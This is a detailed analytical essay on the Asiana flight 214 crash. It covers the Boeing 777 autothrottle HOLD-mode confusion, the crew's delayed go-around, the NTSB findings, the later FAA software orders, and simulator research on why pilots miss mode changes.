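An instrument landing system has two radio beams. The *localizer* keeps an aircraft lined up with the runway, and the *glideslope* marks the correct descent path, usually at 3 degrees. At San Francisco only the glideslope was out of service. The pilots could still see the runway from 17 miles away, and four lights beside it, the precision approach path indicator (PAPI), showed whether they were on the right path. Each light looks white from above its set angle and red from below it, so two white and two red mean the aircraft is on path. The cockpit's navigation display also showed how far the aircraft was above or below a computed path.

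The NTSB thought this was enough for a successful approach, but the pilot flying told investigators that he was "very concerned" about it, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. Asiana's chief 777 pilot said he could not explain why a pilot with nearly 10,000 flight hours would be concerned. The Los Angeles Times article *Asiana pilot says landing was 'very stressful' before crash* reports that the chief pilot also described him as a veteran who could land airliners manually.

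But total hours are a poor measure of this skill. Bramble, the NTSB investigator, told Rosenkrans that pilots can lose the mental part of it without practice, because they can rely on a glideslope for much of it. Asiana gave its pilots little practice. A simulator instructor who worked for the airline called manual flying a "big scare for everybody", according to *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013*, a summary of the investigation.

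The aircraft drifted above the correct path while slowing to 180 knots, and 8.5 miles from the runway it was about 900 feet too high. When the instructor said it seemed a little high, the pilot flying asked whether he meant too high, then descended faster for less than half a minute. The pilot flying could have checked whether that was enough with a rule of thumb, 300 feet of height for every mile to the runway. By that rule, the aircraft should have been at about 1,900 feet at 6.3 miles, but it was at 2,600.

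The added drag of flaps 20 would have let the aircraft descend more steeply without speeding up, and the aircraft was already slow enough for that setting when the pilot flying called for the landing gear at 8.5 miles. He did not ask for flaps 20 until the aircraft was inside five miles. By then the crew had less than two minutes to lose the extra height, slow down, set the landing flaps, get a landing clearance and complete the checklist.

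### From 1,500 feet to the seawall

The table shows the rest of the approach, with flight data from the NTSB's accident report, as Albright quotes it, and spoken words from Gregor's transcript. The thrust levers reached idle and the autothrottle went into HOLD about 77 seconds before impact.

| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Descent (feet per minute) | Approach lights | Thrust, words and actions |
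|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1,500 | 169 | 1,000 | Not recorded | Autopilot off; levers reach idle 4 seconds later |
| 72 | 1,300 | 165 | 1,000 | 4 white | Idle; pilot flying selects 137 knots |
| 55 | 1,000 | 151 | 1,500 | 4 white | Idle; observer says "sink rate sir" 4 seconds later |
| 35 | 500 | 137 | 1,200 | 3 white, 1 red | Idle; pilot flying asks for the landing checklist |
| 30 | 400 | 134 | 1,100 | 2 white, 2 red | Idle; instructor says "on glide path sir" |
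| 26 | 331 | 130 | 1,000 | 1 white, 3 red | Idle; pilot flying is raising the nose |
| 19 | 219 | 122 | 900 | 4 red | Idle; instructor says "it's low" about 3 seconds later |
| 11 | 124 | 114 | 600 | 4 red | Idle; low-airspeed alert chimes |
| 7 | 90 | 110 | Not given | 4 red | Instructor says "speed" and pushes the levers forward |
| 3 | 39 | 103 | 700 | 4 red | Engines at about 50 percent; stall warning active; "go around" a second later |
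| 0 | Seawall | 106 | Not given | Not given | Engines at about 92 percent |

Only the observer raised an alarm in the first half of this period. Asiana limited the descent rate to 1,000 feet per minute below 1,000 feet, but the aircraft was soon descending at 1,800 feet per minute. The observer called "sink rate" at least twice, and someone not identified in the transcript probably said it a third time. In the transcript, the pilot flying answers "yes sir" half a second after the first call, so an agency report in Wings magazine is wrong to say that neither of the other pilots replied.

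He also acted on the observer's calls, and the descent rate fell to 1,200 feet per minute by the time the aircraft reached 500 feet. But with the engines at idle, he could slow the descent only by raising the nose, which reduced airspeed. Nobody asked why the aircraft was sinking so fast or looked at the engine power.

### Why 500 feet looked right

Asiana required a crew to abandon a visual approach if it was not stable by 500 feet. At that height, flight 214 met several of the conditions for a stable approach. It was lined up with the runway, its flaps and landing gear were in position, the approach lights showed it only slightly high, and its speed was the 137 knots the pilot flying had selected.

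Two other readings were abnormal, which meant that the good readings would not last. The engines were turning at about 24 percent, when a normal approach needed about 56, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. It had lost 14 knots in the previous 20 seconds and was still slowing as it passed through 137 knots. Its high descent rate took it down to the correct path five seconds later and below it about four seconds after that.

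A working autothrottle would have held the speed at 137 knots, so a pilot who believed it was doing so could easily have taken a reading of exactly 137 as confirmation. The pilot could have discovered the mistake by watching the speed for a few seconds or by looking at the thrust levers. According to Cox, none of the three pilots could remember where the levers had been or what power the engines were producing. Albright, a retired pilot, suspects that the pilot flying did not have his hand on the levers, where he would have felt that they were at idle. This is plausible, though nobody recorded where his hands were.

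The rule at 500 feet was meant to identify unstable approaches like this one, but neither pilot announced whether the aircraft met the conditions. An electronic voice announced "five hundred", and a second later the pilot flying asked for the landing checklist. The NTSB said the crew should have gone around. It added that continuing was not unusual, because crews continue about 97 percent of unstable approaches to a landing. If that figure is right, few crews treated the rule as a firm limit.

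Cox thought that the crew would have landed safely without a go-around if they had raised the thrust to its normal approach setting at 500 feet.

### Seventeen seconds to notice, eleven to act

The thrust levers stayed at idle for about 70 seconds, but the crew were in trouble for less time than that, because low power was reasonable at the start, when the aircraft was high and fast. Cox's figure of 28 seconds, counted from when the speed fell below 137 knots, is a better measure.

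Those 28 seconds include a delay in detecting the low speed and a delay in adding thrust. Bramble said that the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed and that the pilot flying took at least 24. Counted from 500 feet, the instructor's 17 seconds end at 200 feet, where he remembered seeing 120 knots and thinking that the autothrottle might not be working. He added thrust 11 seconds later. The pilot flying's 24 seconds end at about the time of the low-airspeed alert.

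The split depends partly on the instructor's memory, and the crew's memories of the approach were not very accurate. He and the pilot flying both recalled seeing one white light and three red at 500 feet, but that pattern appeared about nine seconds later. The observer recalled two white and two red. However, the instructor remembered a speed together with a height, and the flight data recorder recorded the aircraft at 122 knots at 219 feet, so his account of that moment is probably sound.

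It is harder to determine when the pilot flying noticed the low speed. He said that a bright light briefly blinded him while he was raising the nose to avoid four red lights, and that he then looked down at his instruments and saw that the speed was low. The instructor saw no such light. If the pilot flying remembered the order of events correctly, he may have noticed the low speed several seconds earlier than Bramble's figure suggests, and so known about it for longer without correcting it.

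The observer also noticed the speed at around 200 feet, when he saw the red marking for dangerously low speed moving up the display. He thought this was 5 or 10 seconds before impact, but it was about 18. The transcript attributes no warning to him after his calls about the sink rate.

### When the go-around began

Published accounts place the go-around between 11 and 1.5 seconds before impact. Most of these accounts describe different events, and some use preliminary data. FlightGlobal reported the day after the crash that the pilots had attempted a go-around about 1.5 seconds before impact. In *Accident Boeing 777-28EER HL7742, Saturday 6 July 2013*, Aviation Safety Network reports that the throttles moved forward 8 seconds before impact.

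| Source | Figure given | Event it best fits in the final data |
|---|---|---|
| AOPA | 11 seconds before impact | The last moment when a go-around would probably have worked |
| Aviation Safety Network | 8 seconds, 125 feet, 112 knots | The instructor pushing the levers forward, with too great a height |
| NTSB slides | 90 feet, 110 knots | The instructor saying "speed", just before he moved the levers |
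| Cox | 86 feet, 109 knots | The levers moving forward, about 7 seconds before impact |
| Rosenkrans | 58 feet | About 5 seconds before impact, just after the autothrottle left HOLD |
| *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013* | 29 feet | The instructor saying "go around", 2.5 seconds before impact |
| FlightGlobal | 1.5 seconds | The same words, as investigators first timed them |

The takeover is best placed at about 7 seconds before impact, at just under 90 feet, when a pilot first added thrust. A pilot called "go around" about four seconds later, but the call changed nothing because the thrust levers were already forward.

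AOPA's article says that the crew started the go-around 11 seconds before impact and that starting nine seconds sooner could have prevented the crash. The 11-second figure is almost certainly a mistake, because according to the NTSB, that was the time by which the crew had to start. The nine-second figure may be counted from the spoken go-around call, since nine seconds before that call is about 11 seconds before impact.

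### The last chance, and when wakeup would have acted

The NTSB's tests showed that a go-around from 124 feet, 11 seconds before impact, would probably have kept the aircraft off the ground. The instructor started the go-around about four seconds too late. The engines took a little over three seconds to go from idle to about 50 percent, still below the setting for a normal approach. They were close to full power when the aircraft hit the seawall.

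The low-airspeed alert came at almost the last moment for recovery. The crew would have had to recognize the chime and add full thrust at once to avoid the crash, but the instructor took about four seconds to react. The NTSB explained that Boeing had designed the alert for cruise, when a crew has more height in which to recover. A useful warning on approach has to account for the aircraft's height and the time its engines need to respond.

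If HOLD had not prevented it, wakeup would have engaged an estimated 20 seconds before impact, when the aircraft was at roughly 230 feet. This estimate assumes that speed fell steadily between two recorded values. Without that assumption, the range is 25 to 18 seconds before impact.

On the central estimate, wakeup would have added thrust nine seconds before the last chance for a go-around, and at the latest, seven seconds before it. This margin is less reassuring than it looks because the two times involve different maneuvers. The NTSB's 11-second figure assumes the crew applied go-around thrust and climbed away. Wakeup would have added thrust only to bring the speed back to 137 knots, while the pilot flying was still below the correct path and pulling the nose up. Even so, the thrust would have come early enough to make a crash much less likely.

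Wakeup would have engaged only about two seconds before the instructor noticed the low speed. Its main advantage was that it would have acted immediately, about 13 seconds before he acted.

### Why nobody noticed the speed sooner

Bramble said the investigators considered the crew's mistaken beliefs about the automation the main reason for the slow detection. A heavy workload makes people check an automated reading even less often, and the NTSB also named workload and fatigue as causes.

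The transcript supports the point about workload before 500 feet. About eight minutes before the crash, when the aircraft was higher and the crew had more time, the instructor read "hold" and "flight level change speed" aloud from the display, and the pilot flying acknowledged them. So this crew could notice HOLD and call it out. When the autothrottle entered HOLD again on final approach, they were busier and did not expect the change.

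Workload is a weaker explanation for the instructor's delay after 500 feet. Bramble mentioned the landing checklist, but the instructor declared it complete about a second after the pilot flying asked for it. The instructor may have been working through it silently beforehand. After the pilot flying acknowledged that they were on the glide path, nobody spoke for 11 seconds and there were no radio calls, while the speed fell from 134 knots to about 120. The pilot flying was busy trying to slow the descent and follow the lights by hand, but the instructor's main job was to watch the instruments.

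The pilot flying had also made it harder to feel the aircraft slowing, because he never trimmed after disconnecting the autopilot. On the 777, a pilot normally adjusts the *trim* so that the control column needs no steady push or pull at the current speed. If the aircraft then slows, the pilot has to pull to keep the nose up. Without trimming, he was already pulling with 15 or 20 pounds of force at approach speed. As the aircraft slowed further, the force rose only to 22 or 23 pounds, which is much harder to notice than a pull that starts from nothing. Bramble thought this habit might have come from the pilot's time on the A320, which he had not had to trim by hand. The NTSB concluded that with more manual flying in the 777, the pilot would most likely have trimmed better, recognized the falling speed and added power.

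Fatigue probably slowed all of this, but nobody can say by how many seconds. The aircraft landed at nearly 3:30 a.m. Seoul time, when people are least alert, and the pilot flying had slept too little before the flight. The two main pilots could rest for about five hours on the way. The NTSB said only that fatigue "likely degraded" their performance.

### Who could order a go-around

After noticing the low speed, the instructor still had about seven seconds in which a go-around would probably have worked. Misunderstanding the autothrottle may have delayed him briefly, since he first had to accept that a system he trusted was not controlling the speed, but he did not need to know why the speed was low to add thrust.

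The pilot flying told investigators that when he saw three red lights, he thought a fourth would make him fail the training flight and embarrass him. So he raised the nose to avoid it while the engines were at idle, which slowed the aircraft, and the fourth light turned red anyway. His fear seems to have kept him focused on the descent path when he should have been watching the speed.

He also believed that he could not order a go-around. According to the Southeast Missourian newspaper, he said the decision belonged to the captain or an instructor, and added, "That is very hard to explain; that is our culture." But Asiana's written procedures made every crew member responsible for confirming that an approach was stable, and required a go-around if it was not. They also stated that going around did not mean anyone had done something wrong, though some pilots apparently doubted this. The simulator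 instructor who described the fear of manual flying thought pilots avoided flying manually partly because they expected the company to blame them if they ended up going around.

The NTSB called the problem role confusion. Each pilot thought the other was responsible for starting the go-around, possibly because Asiana's policies were inconsistent about who had the authority. Bramble also pointed to the fact that this was a training flight. The instructor started more actions than a monitoring pilot normally would, and the pilot flying deferred to him more than usual. This could happen on a training flight at any airline, so it is at least as good an explanation as national culture.

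One detail that newspapers cited as evidence of deference is doubtful. The Southeast Missourian reported that the pilot flying had not worn sunglasses, despite the bright light, because he thought it disrespectful in front of his instructor. But in the transcript, 39 minutes before the crash, the instructor asked why he did not wear them, and he answered that he took them off on approach to help him focus. He may have said this out of politeness, but his instructor had plainly not objected to sunglasses.

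Uncertainty over authority explains the pilot flying's inaction better than the instructor's. The instructor commanded the flight, and when he acted, he pushed the thrust levers forward without asking anyone. His delay probably came more from surprise and the difficulty of judging when to stop letting a trainee correct his own mistakes. The NTSB thought practice supervising a trainee on a real flight would have better prepared him to step in promptly.

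The instructor's choice of words also delayed the response. About 17 seconds before impact, with the speed near 120 knots, he said "it's low", and he may have meant either the speed or the height. The pilot flying apparently took it to mean the height, because he answered "yeah" and pulled the nose up further, which reduced the speed again. The instructor did not say "speed" until nine seconds later. If he had said that the first time, the pilot flying would have had five to six seconds to push the thrust levers forward while a go-around could still have worked.

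## The dispute over the 777's design, and what was changed

Pilots and regulators had come across the gap in the autothrottle's speed protection before flight 214 crashed. In 2010 an FAA test pilot was flying a Boeing 787, which has essentially the same autothrottle logic as the 777, when other traffic interrupted a flight level change. The autothrottle went into HOLD and the aircraft began to slow. He expected the autothrottle to wake up and add thrust, but it did not.

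Stephen Boyd, an FAA manager, described the flight at the NTSB's hearing on the Asiana crash. He said the test pilot noticed the speed falling, let it keep falling to "see what would happen", and eventually added thrust himself. The pilot had not realized that the autothrottle could not wake up because, in Boyd's words, it was "already awake".

The test pilot had about 500 hours in the 777 and the pilot flying Asiana 214 had 33, so inexperience and Asiana's training can't fully explain the misunderstanding. But the test pilot's flight shows that a pilot can hold this false belief and still take over in time if he is watching the speed. The comparison is a little unfair to the Asiana crew, because a test pilot's job is to look for odd behavior, and if he had been close to the ground, he would hardly have let the speed keep falling just to see what happened.

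He raised his concern with the FAA's certification officials. In 2011 the agency "strongly encouraged" Boeing to make wakeup work in all modes on the 787, according to Aviation Week's *FAA 'Strongly Encouraged' Autothrottle Change*. The European Aviation Safety Agency said that year that the exception was inconsistent from a pilot's viewpoint. Boeing kept the logic but added a clearer warning to the 787's manual.

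So two regulators had recognized two years before the crash that the exception could mislead pilots. Neither required a change, probably because the aircraft met the rules. AIN's *FAA Seeks Comments on Low-Speed Alerting Design Updates* (2014) reports that, according to the FAA, other aircraft whose crews had not noticed their speed falling had also met the standards of their time. But the agency now thought the low-speed alerts on some of them were inadequate.

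The third warning came from the Asiana ground instructor who had told his students about the exception. Accounts differ on whether he had encountered it three times himself or, as AIN reports, knew of at least three cases in which it had confused other pilots. Either way, it had surprised people on ordinary flights as well as test flights. None of these cases led to an accident, so the pilots evidently corrected the speed in time. That may be why the airline did not treat them as urgent.

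### Asiana's case against the design

In its submission to the NTSB, which the board released in the spring of 2014, Asiana acknowledged that its pilots had failed to monitor and maintain a safe speed, KQED reported. But the airline argued that they had reasonably believed the autothrottle was controlling the speed, and that the aircraft's design had contributed to the failure.

According to AIN (2014), Asiana complained that inconsistent automation logic had disabled the protection against low speed, that the warning that the autothrottle had stopped maintaining speed was "inadequate", and that the low-airspeed alert came too late for a crew to recover during a landing approach. The airline thought the autothrottle should have kept maintaining speed after the pilot put it in HOLD. It also wanted an audible warning whenever the autothrottle switched to a mode in which it stopped maintaining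 speed. John Cox, a safety consultant and former airline pilot (not Roger Cox, the NTSB investigator), told reporters that "Asiana has a point", according to KQED.

The complaint about logic is persuasive, because few pilots would guess that leaving the autothrottle on could protect them less than disconnecting it. The NTSB agreed with the complaint about the low-airspeed alert.

The request for an audible warning is weaker, because HOLD appears routinely in descents and crews would soon pay little attention to a sound that came with it every time. A warning that sounded only when the autothrottle was in HOLD, the autopilot was off and the aircraft was near the ground would have been more useful, because that combination is unusual and dangerous.

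### Boeing's defense

Boeing said the autothrottle had worked as designed and the crew had many other cues. The autothrottle's logic had been in service on the company's widebody aircraft since the early 1980s, and the manual listed the exception. The crew could see the word HOLD, a falling speed and idle engines on their displays, and four red lights outside. A pilot who paid attention to any of these could have added thrust without knowing about wakeup.

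HOLD is also useful. In the forum discussion where Uplinker criticized its name, another pilot gave the example of descending toward the tops of some clouds with the engines at idle. In HOLD, the pilot can push the levers forward for a minute or two to descend more gently and avoid turbulence, then pull them back, without changing modes. This would be impossible if the autothrottle took back control as soon as the pilot let go, as Asiana wanted. Other pilots in the discussion, one of whom called HOLD "a fairly stupid mode", preferred to select a slower descent in vertical speed mode.

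The 777's long service record shows that crews can fly safely with this logic, but they may do so without understanding it. A pilot who watches the airspeed and keeps a hand on the thrust levers may never discover that the autothrottle does not wake up in HOLD. Sumwalt told the board that other 777 operators had said their pilots did not understand HOLD well.

Boeing's argument about the other cues is much stronger, and the test pilot's flight supports it, but it explains only why the crew should have saved the aircraft. The logic could still have played a part in putting the aircraft in danger, so Asiana and Boeing could both be right. The NTSB's conclusions fall roughly between their positions.

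### What the NTSB decided

The NTSB gave the accident a four-part probable cause:

- The crew mismanaged the descent during the visual approach.
- The pilot flying unintentionally deactivated automatic airspeed control.
- The crew did not monitor airspeed adequately.
- The crew delayed the go-around after becoming aware that the aircraft was too low and too slow.

Only the second part concerns the mode change, and the board described it as something the pilot did. The board addressed the design in the first of five contributing factors, citing the complexity of the autothrottle, autopilot and flight director systems, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The other factors were the crew's nonstandard communication about those systems, the pilot flying's inadequate training in visual approaches, the instructor's inadequate supervision, and fatigue.

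The wording about complexity could mean either that the systems were too complicated or that they were acceptable but badly explained. The NTSB's summary of its report is clearer, because it lists "reduced design complexity" as a need alongside better training. Boeing rejected the conclusion that the 777's automated systems had contributed to the accident at all, according to ATW's *Boeing*, a trade magazine report.

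The board members emphasized different points. Christopher Hart, the acting chairman, said the crew had relied too much on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted, and that the human must be in charge even in a highly automated aircraft, according to AirlineRatings' *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings*. But he also said that good design should minimize surprises. Sumwalt stressed that other 777 and 787 pilots had misunderstood how the autothrottle and autopilot worked together, FlightGlobal reported. One board member asked why an experienced FAA test pilot would have misunderstood the logic if it was so clear.

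That is a fair question, and pointing to the age of the logic does not answer it. But nobody has measured how many 777 pilots held this belief in 2013. The evidence comes from one test pilot, a few instructors and what some operators told Sumwalt. It shows that the pilot flying was not unusual, but not that most pilots would have made his mistake.

### What the board asked for

The NTSB issued 27 recommendations: 15 to the FAA, four to Asiana, two to Boeing, and six to other bodies about firefighting and rescue. The table lists the main recommendations about flying, drawn from the board's letters and Werfelman (2014).

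| Subject | Addressed to | What the NTSB asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Autothrottle training | FAA | Require Boeing to develop 777 training that explains the autothrottle's modes and wakeup better |
| Wakeup demonstration | FAA | Require training to show when the autothrottle does not protect against low speed |
| Teaching methods | FAA | Convene experts to find the best ways of teaching pilots how automation works |
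| Design review | FAA | Convene a special certification review of how the 777's automatic systems control airspeed |
| Low-energy alert | FAA | Develop an alert suited to the phase of flight |
| Use of automation | Asiana | Reinforce the rules for working the mode control panel and calling out changes |
| Instructors | Asiana | Have an experienced instructor observe new ones until they are proficient |
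| Flight directors | Asiana | Tell pilots to turn both off after disconnecting the autopilot on a visual approach, unless they are following them |
| Manual flying | Asiana | Provide more of it, in training and on passenger flights |

The instruction to turn off both flight directors was the simplest remedy on the list. It needs no new equipment and restores speed control even if the crew does not know it was missing. But the crew has to move two switches at a busy time, and on flight 214 one of them stayed on.

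The NTSB, which cannot enforce its recommendations, asked Asiana to reply within 90 days. The FAA can require training at US airlines, but South Korea regulates Asiana. The US Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General later found that the FAA was leading an international group on pilots' use of automation, but that countries' rules on it still varied. This makes it harder to tell how much training has improved worldwide than to trace the changes to the aircraft, which the FAA has made compulsory.

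### New logic for HOLD

Boeing changed the logic, although it denied that the autothrottle had contributed to the crash. According to FAA (2022), a proposed order, an investigation of the San Francisco accident found the 777's low-speed protection insufficient. Boeing then developed version 17B of the software for the aircraft's main information system. The new version gave the autothrottle more authority and made the low-airspeed alert sound earlier.

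In *777 FLCH getting stall protection*, an online post, the airline pilot punkalouver (2019) quoted manual text with one set of notes for the older aircraft in a fleet and another for the newer ones. In the newer aircraft, the autothrottle leaves HOLD, changes to THR and adds thrust if the speed falls into the *amber band*, a marking on the speed display for speeds below the normal minimum for maneuvering. This is very probably the version 17B logic, although the post does not include a version number.

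The new protection is gentler than the wakeup the pilot flying Asiana 214 expected. According to the manual text in *777 Autothrottle wake up*, the older feature restored the selected speed or the minimum maneuvering speed, whichever was higher. The new logic adds thrust in proportion to how far the speed has fallen into the amber band, and reaches full climb thrust only when the stall warning activates. It may therefore stop the speed from falling without bringing it back to the target.

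This might not have saved flight 214. The stall warning came only a few seconds before impact, too late for full climb thrust to help. But the autothrottle would have begun adding thrust earlier, probably before the low-airspeed alert sounded 11 seconds before impact. The aircraft would have lost speed more slowly, and the pilots might have noticed the levers moving or heard the engines. With the earlier alert as well, they would have had a considerably better chance.

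### A fix that brought its own fault

Version 17B introduced a new problem. During one landing, the autothrottle had already changed to IDLE mode when the pilot decided to go around and pushed the thrust levers forward by hand. The autothrottle should have disconnected, but it stayed in IDLE and moved the levers back when the pilot released them, and the aircraft became dangerously slow. The FAA warned that the problem could lead to a stall near the ground.

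The 787 had the same problem. Boeing's Block Point 4.0 software update improved its low-speed protection, but a crew later reported that the thrust had returned to idle after they increased it by hand during an abandoned landing. On both aircraft, a change meant to help pilots who had forgotten about thrust could remove thrust that pilots had just added. Boeing corrected the fault with version 17C on the 777 and Block Point 4.1 on the 787.

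These faults help explain why the FAA took so long to make the changes mandatory. It had intended to require the first 787 update, but had to wait more than three years for a corrected version (FAA, 2024). Waiting was reasonable, since the agency could hardly order airlines to install software with a known fault, but it left some aircraft with the old gap in their protection.

| Aircraft | Required software | FAA order took effect | Time allowed | US aircraft affected |
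|---|---|---|---|---|
| 777 (five models already in service) | Version 17C, which includes the 17B changes | April 23, 2024 | 36 months | 353 |
| 787 | Block Point 4.1 and a display update | October 23, 2024 | 6 months | 125 |

The 777 order came almost 11 years after the crash. Its deadline is April 2027, so as of December 2026, US airlines can still legally fly a 777 with the old logic. The 787 deadline passed in April 2025.

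The main obstacle on the 777 was old hardware. The first version of the aircraft's information system cannot run the new software, so operators with that version have to replace it (FAA final order on the 777, 2024). The FAA estimated that about 100 US aircraft might need the replacement, at up to $762,500 each in additional parts. Air Peace and United asked for 48 months to do the work, and the FAA refused. A cargo airline objected that the old hardware had no known safety problem, but the FAA replied that the software running on it was unsafe. On the 787, the software was free and the labor cost about $600 per aircraft.

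Boeing objected to the orders' wording. It asked the FAA to remove the statement that the 777 fleet had insufficient low-speed protection, and a similar one about the 787. It also wanted the FAA to delete a warning from the proposed 787 order, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2023), that crews might believe they had a speed protection that the older software did not provide. That is almost exactly what happened on Asiana 214. The FAA kept low-speed protection among its reasons for both orders. These were the first orders to require updates that dealt with the problem, as the FAA had never required the earlier ones.

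Neither order covers the 777X, the newer version of the 777, which was not yet in service when the FAA issued them. The orders are not evidence either way about its autothrottle. They also leave out the 767, where Roger Cox said the logic began, and the 747-8, which cougar said had the same wakeup exception. Boeing may have dealt with those aircraft separately, but the orders do not require it to.

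### Which changes prevent the confusion

The new software does not prevent mode confusion. A pilot can still put the autothrottle in HOLD without noticing and wrongly believe that it is keeping the aircraft at its approach speed. A pilot may also believe that the autothrottle will step in before the aircraft gets dangerously slow, and Boeing has made that belief largely true. This is probably the most valuable change, because it works even if nobody in the cockpit understands the system or is looking at the speed.

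Turning off both flight directors comes closer to preventing the confusion itself, because it puts the autothrottle back in SPD, the mode that pilots like the one flying Asiana 214 assume it is in. If Boeing had made the autothrottle return to SPD automatically whenever a pilot disconnected the autopilot, it would also have had to change the flight director's mode. Otherwise, a pilot following the flight director by hand would be using pitch to control speed while the autothrottle used thrust to do the same.

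Better training and manuals directly address the false belief, but they may not work well alone. A ground instructor had warned the pilot flying about the exception in class, and he still trusted wakeup on the approach. A simulator session in which wakeup does not activate would probably be more memorable than a remark in a classroom, so the NTSB's request for such a demonstration was better than a request for more explanation alone.

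The remaining changes would mostly help pilots take over sooner. An earlier alert warns a crew of low speed, whatever they believe about the autothrottle. More manual flying makes pilots more likely to feel the aircraft slowing, and better-prepared instructors should step in sooner. On flight 214, the instructor needed to act only about four seconds earlier, so even a small improvement could have been enough.

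The changes have also created a temporary risk. In a mixed fleet like the one punkalouver described, a pilot can fly a 777 that adds thrust in HOLD one day and one that does not the next. A pilot who has come to rely on the new protection would be at risk in the older aircraft. Airlines can warn pilots about the difference, but they must rely on pilots to remember it until every aircraft has the new software.

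## Experiments on why people miss mode changes

Accident investigators can seldom tell whether a pilot failed to look at a display or looked without understanding it, because they depend on what the crew remembers. In a simulator, researchers can change a mode, record where the pilot looks, and test what the pilot knows.

### What 20 pilots knew about their automation

In the early 1990s, Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had flown the type for an airline, and the other six had almost finished training on it. Each flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor as the second pilot. The researchers planned the flight around situations that their earlier surveys suggested would cause trouble, and they asked questions during quiet periods.

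Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks, such as changing the route, but the group did much worse with unusual ones. Just before takeoff, for example, each pilot had to say how to abandon it at 40 knots. On this aircraft, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers to takeoff thrust until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. The autothrottle then changes to a mode called THR HOLD and leaves the levers where they are. A pilot who pulls the levers back at 40 knots therefore has to disconnect the autothrottle too, or it will push them forward again. Sixteen pilots didn't mention disconnecting it. When asked directly, three realized their mistake, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand just in case.

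These pilots expected the autothrottle to leave the levers alone when it would have moved them. The pilot flying Asiana 214 made the opposite mistake, expecting the autothrottle to move the levers when it was leaving them alone.

| Question | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| How would you abandon a takeoff at 40 knots? | 4 disconnected the autothrottle without prompting |
| Which autothrottle modes will the display show during takeoff? | 5 named both main ones; 3 more named only THR HOLD |
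| When does go-around mode become available? | 5 knew the altitude |
| What happens if you select too steep a climb in vertical speed mode? | 9 knew that the autopilot would change mode by itself |
| How does the system control speed in its two types of automatic descent? | 9 knew for one type, 8 for the other |

One set of wrong answers is even closer to what happened on Asiana 214. The researchers asked how to leave the automatic approach mode once the aircraft was following the radio beams to the runway. One correct way was to turn off the autopilot and both flight directors. Five pilots thought turning off either the autopilot or the flight directors would be enough. The Asiana crew disconnected the autopilot and turned off one flight director, which left the aircraft in FLCH SPD.

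Experience helped less than might be expected. Trainees and experienced pilots differed greatly on only three of the planned tasks, although five of the six trainees forgot at least once to engage a mode after entering a new target, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. One pilot told the researchers afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots apparently learn enough to make the system work on ordinary flights and seldom discover the rest.

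These figures are rough, because the pilots were volunteers and there were only 20 of them. If 16 of 20 make a mistake, the true proportion among similar pilots could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent. The pilots also described the procedure rather than carrying it out, and a pilot who felt the levers moving forward might well have stopped them. The study is still good evidence that working pilots commonly misunderstood an autothrottle two decades before the San Francisco crash. It is less relevant to the Royal Majesty, whose officers said they knew what SOL and DR meant.

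On the same flight, the researchers tested whether pilots would notice a failure of the glideslope signal. They made it fail at about 3,000 feet, and the glideslope pointer and flight director bars disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to realize this, although they were looking straight at the display. Nobody timed them exactly, but an aircraft descending from 3,000 feet at a normal rate of about 700 feet per minute reaches the ground in little more than four minutes.

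Sarter and Woods concluded that removing an indication may be a poor way to show that something is wrong. The second officer of the Royal Majesty faced a similar problem when the BB buoy did not appear, because he had to notice its absence and then decide what it meant.

### Where pilots look

*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes a later study by Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois that tracked pilots' eye movements. The researchers wanted to know whether monitoring broke down because pilots scanned their instruments badly or because they did not know what to expect from the system. Ten captains and ten first officers flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers artificially changed the pitch mode on the display twice and the autothrottle mode once to see whether the pilots would notice, and tested the pilots' understanding afterward.

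The results, published in 2007, pointed to both. The pilots looked at basic flight information much more than at the mode indications. They often failed to check modes they had selected themselves or to notice automatic changes. At other times they looked at an indication but did not think about it enough to work out what it meant for the aircraft.

Pilots' usual neglect of mode text helps explain why nobody noticed the word HOLD on Asiana 214. It is less useful for explaining why the crew also missed the falling airspeed, because the pilots in the simulator did watch basic information such as speed. Something more than this usual neglect was therefore involved.

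On the Royal Majesty, the officers had to copy down the position from the GPS receiver every hour. Over 33 hours, somebody would have read figures about 30 times on the same small screen that showed SOL and DR. Failure to look at the screen can hardly explain why they missed the letters, so the pilots who looked at a mode indication without taking in its meaning are a better comparison.

*Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, concludes more generally from such results that people can look at an indication without being aware of it, and can be aware of something without having looked at it. In a 2006 experiment, for example, airline crews kept track of the autopilot in various ways and relied little on the mode text. Even a perfect record of the Asiana pilots' eye movements would not have shown whether they understood HOLD.

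Boeing had already recognized this part of the problem. Mumaw's slides outlined material to help airlines teach the automation of the 757 and 767. In the example of flight level change (FLCH), the material was to cover what the mode was good for, when not to use it, and how it could lead a pilot "into a trap". That was 13 years before the crew of Asiana 214 fell into the "FLCH trap" in a 777. Mumaw also noted that pilots had difficulty learning such things on ordinary flights, where they got little feedback and had no teacher.

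In the 747-400 study, someone helping to run the experiment sat in the second pilot's seat, so the results show how one pilot monitors, not how a crew does. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of both pilots in 17 Boeing 737 crews. When the autopilot was on, both pilots tended to shift their attention from the attitude display to the navigation display, so the second pilot did not make up for what the first neglected. Jarvis suggested that what investigators call inadequate monitoring may be two pilots watching the same things.

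The Asiana pilots were flying without the autopilot, so the comparison is not exact. But in the last half minute before the instructor called "speed", the few remarks they made about the flight mostly concerned the descent path, which suggests that both were concentrating on it. If so, giving the instructor a separate task, such as calling out the speed, would have been more useful than telling him to monitor harder.

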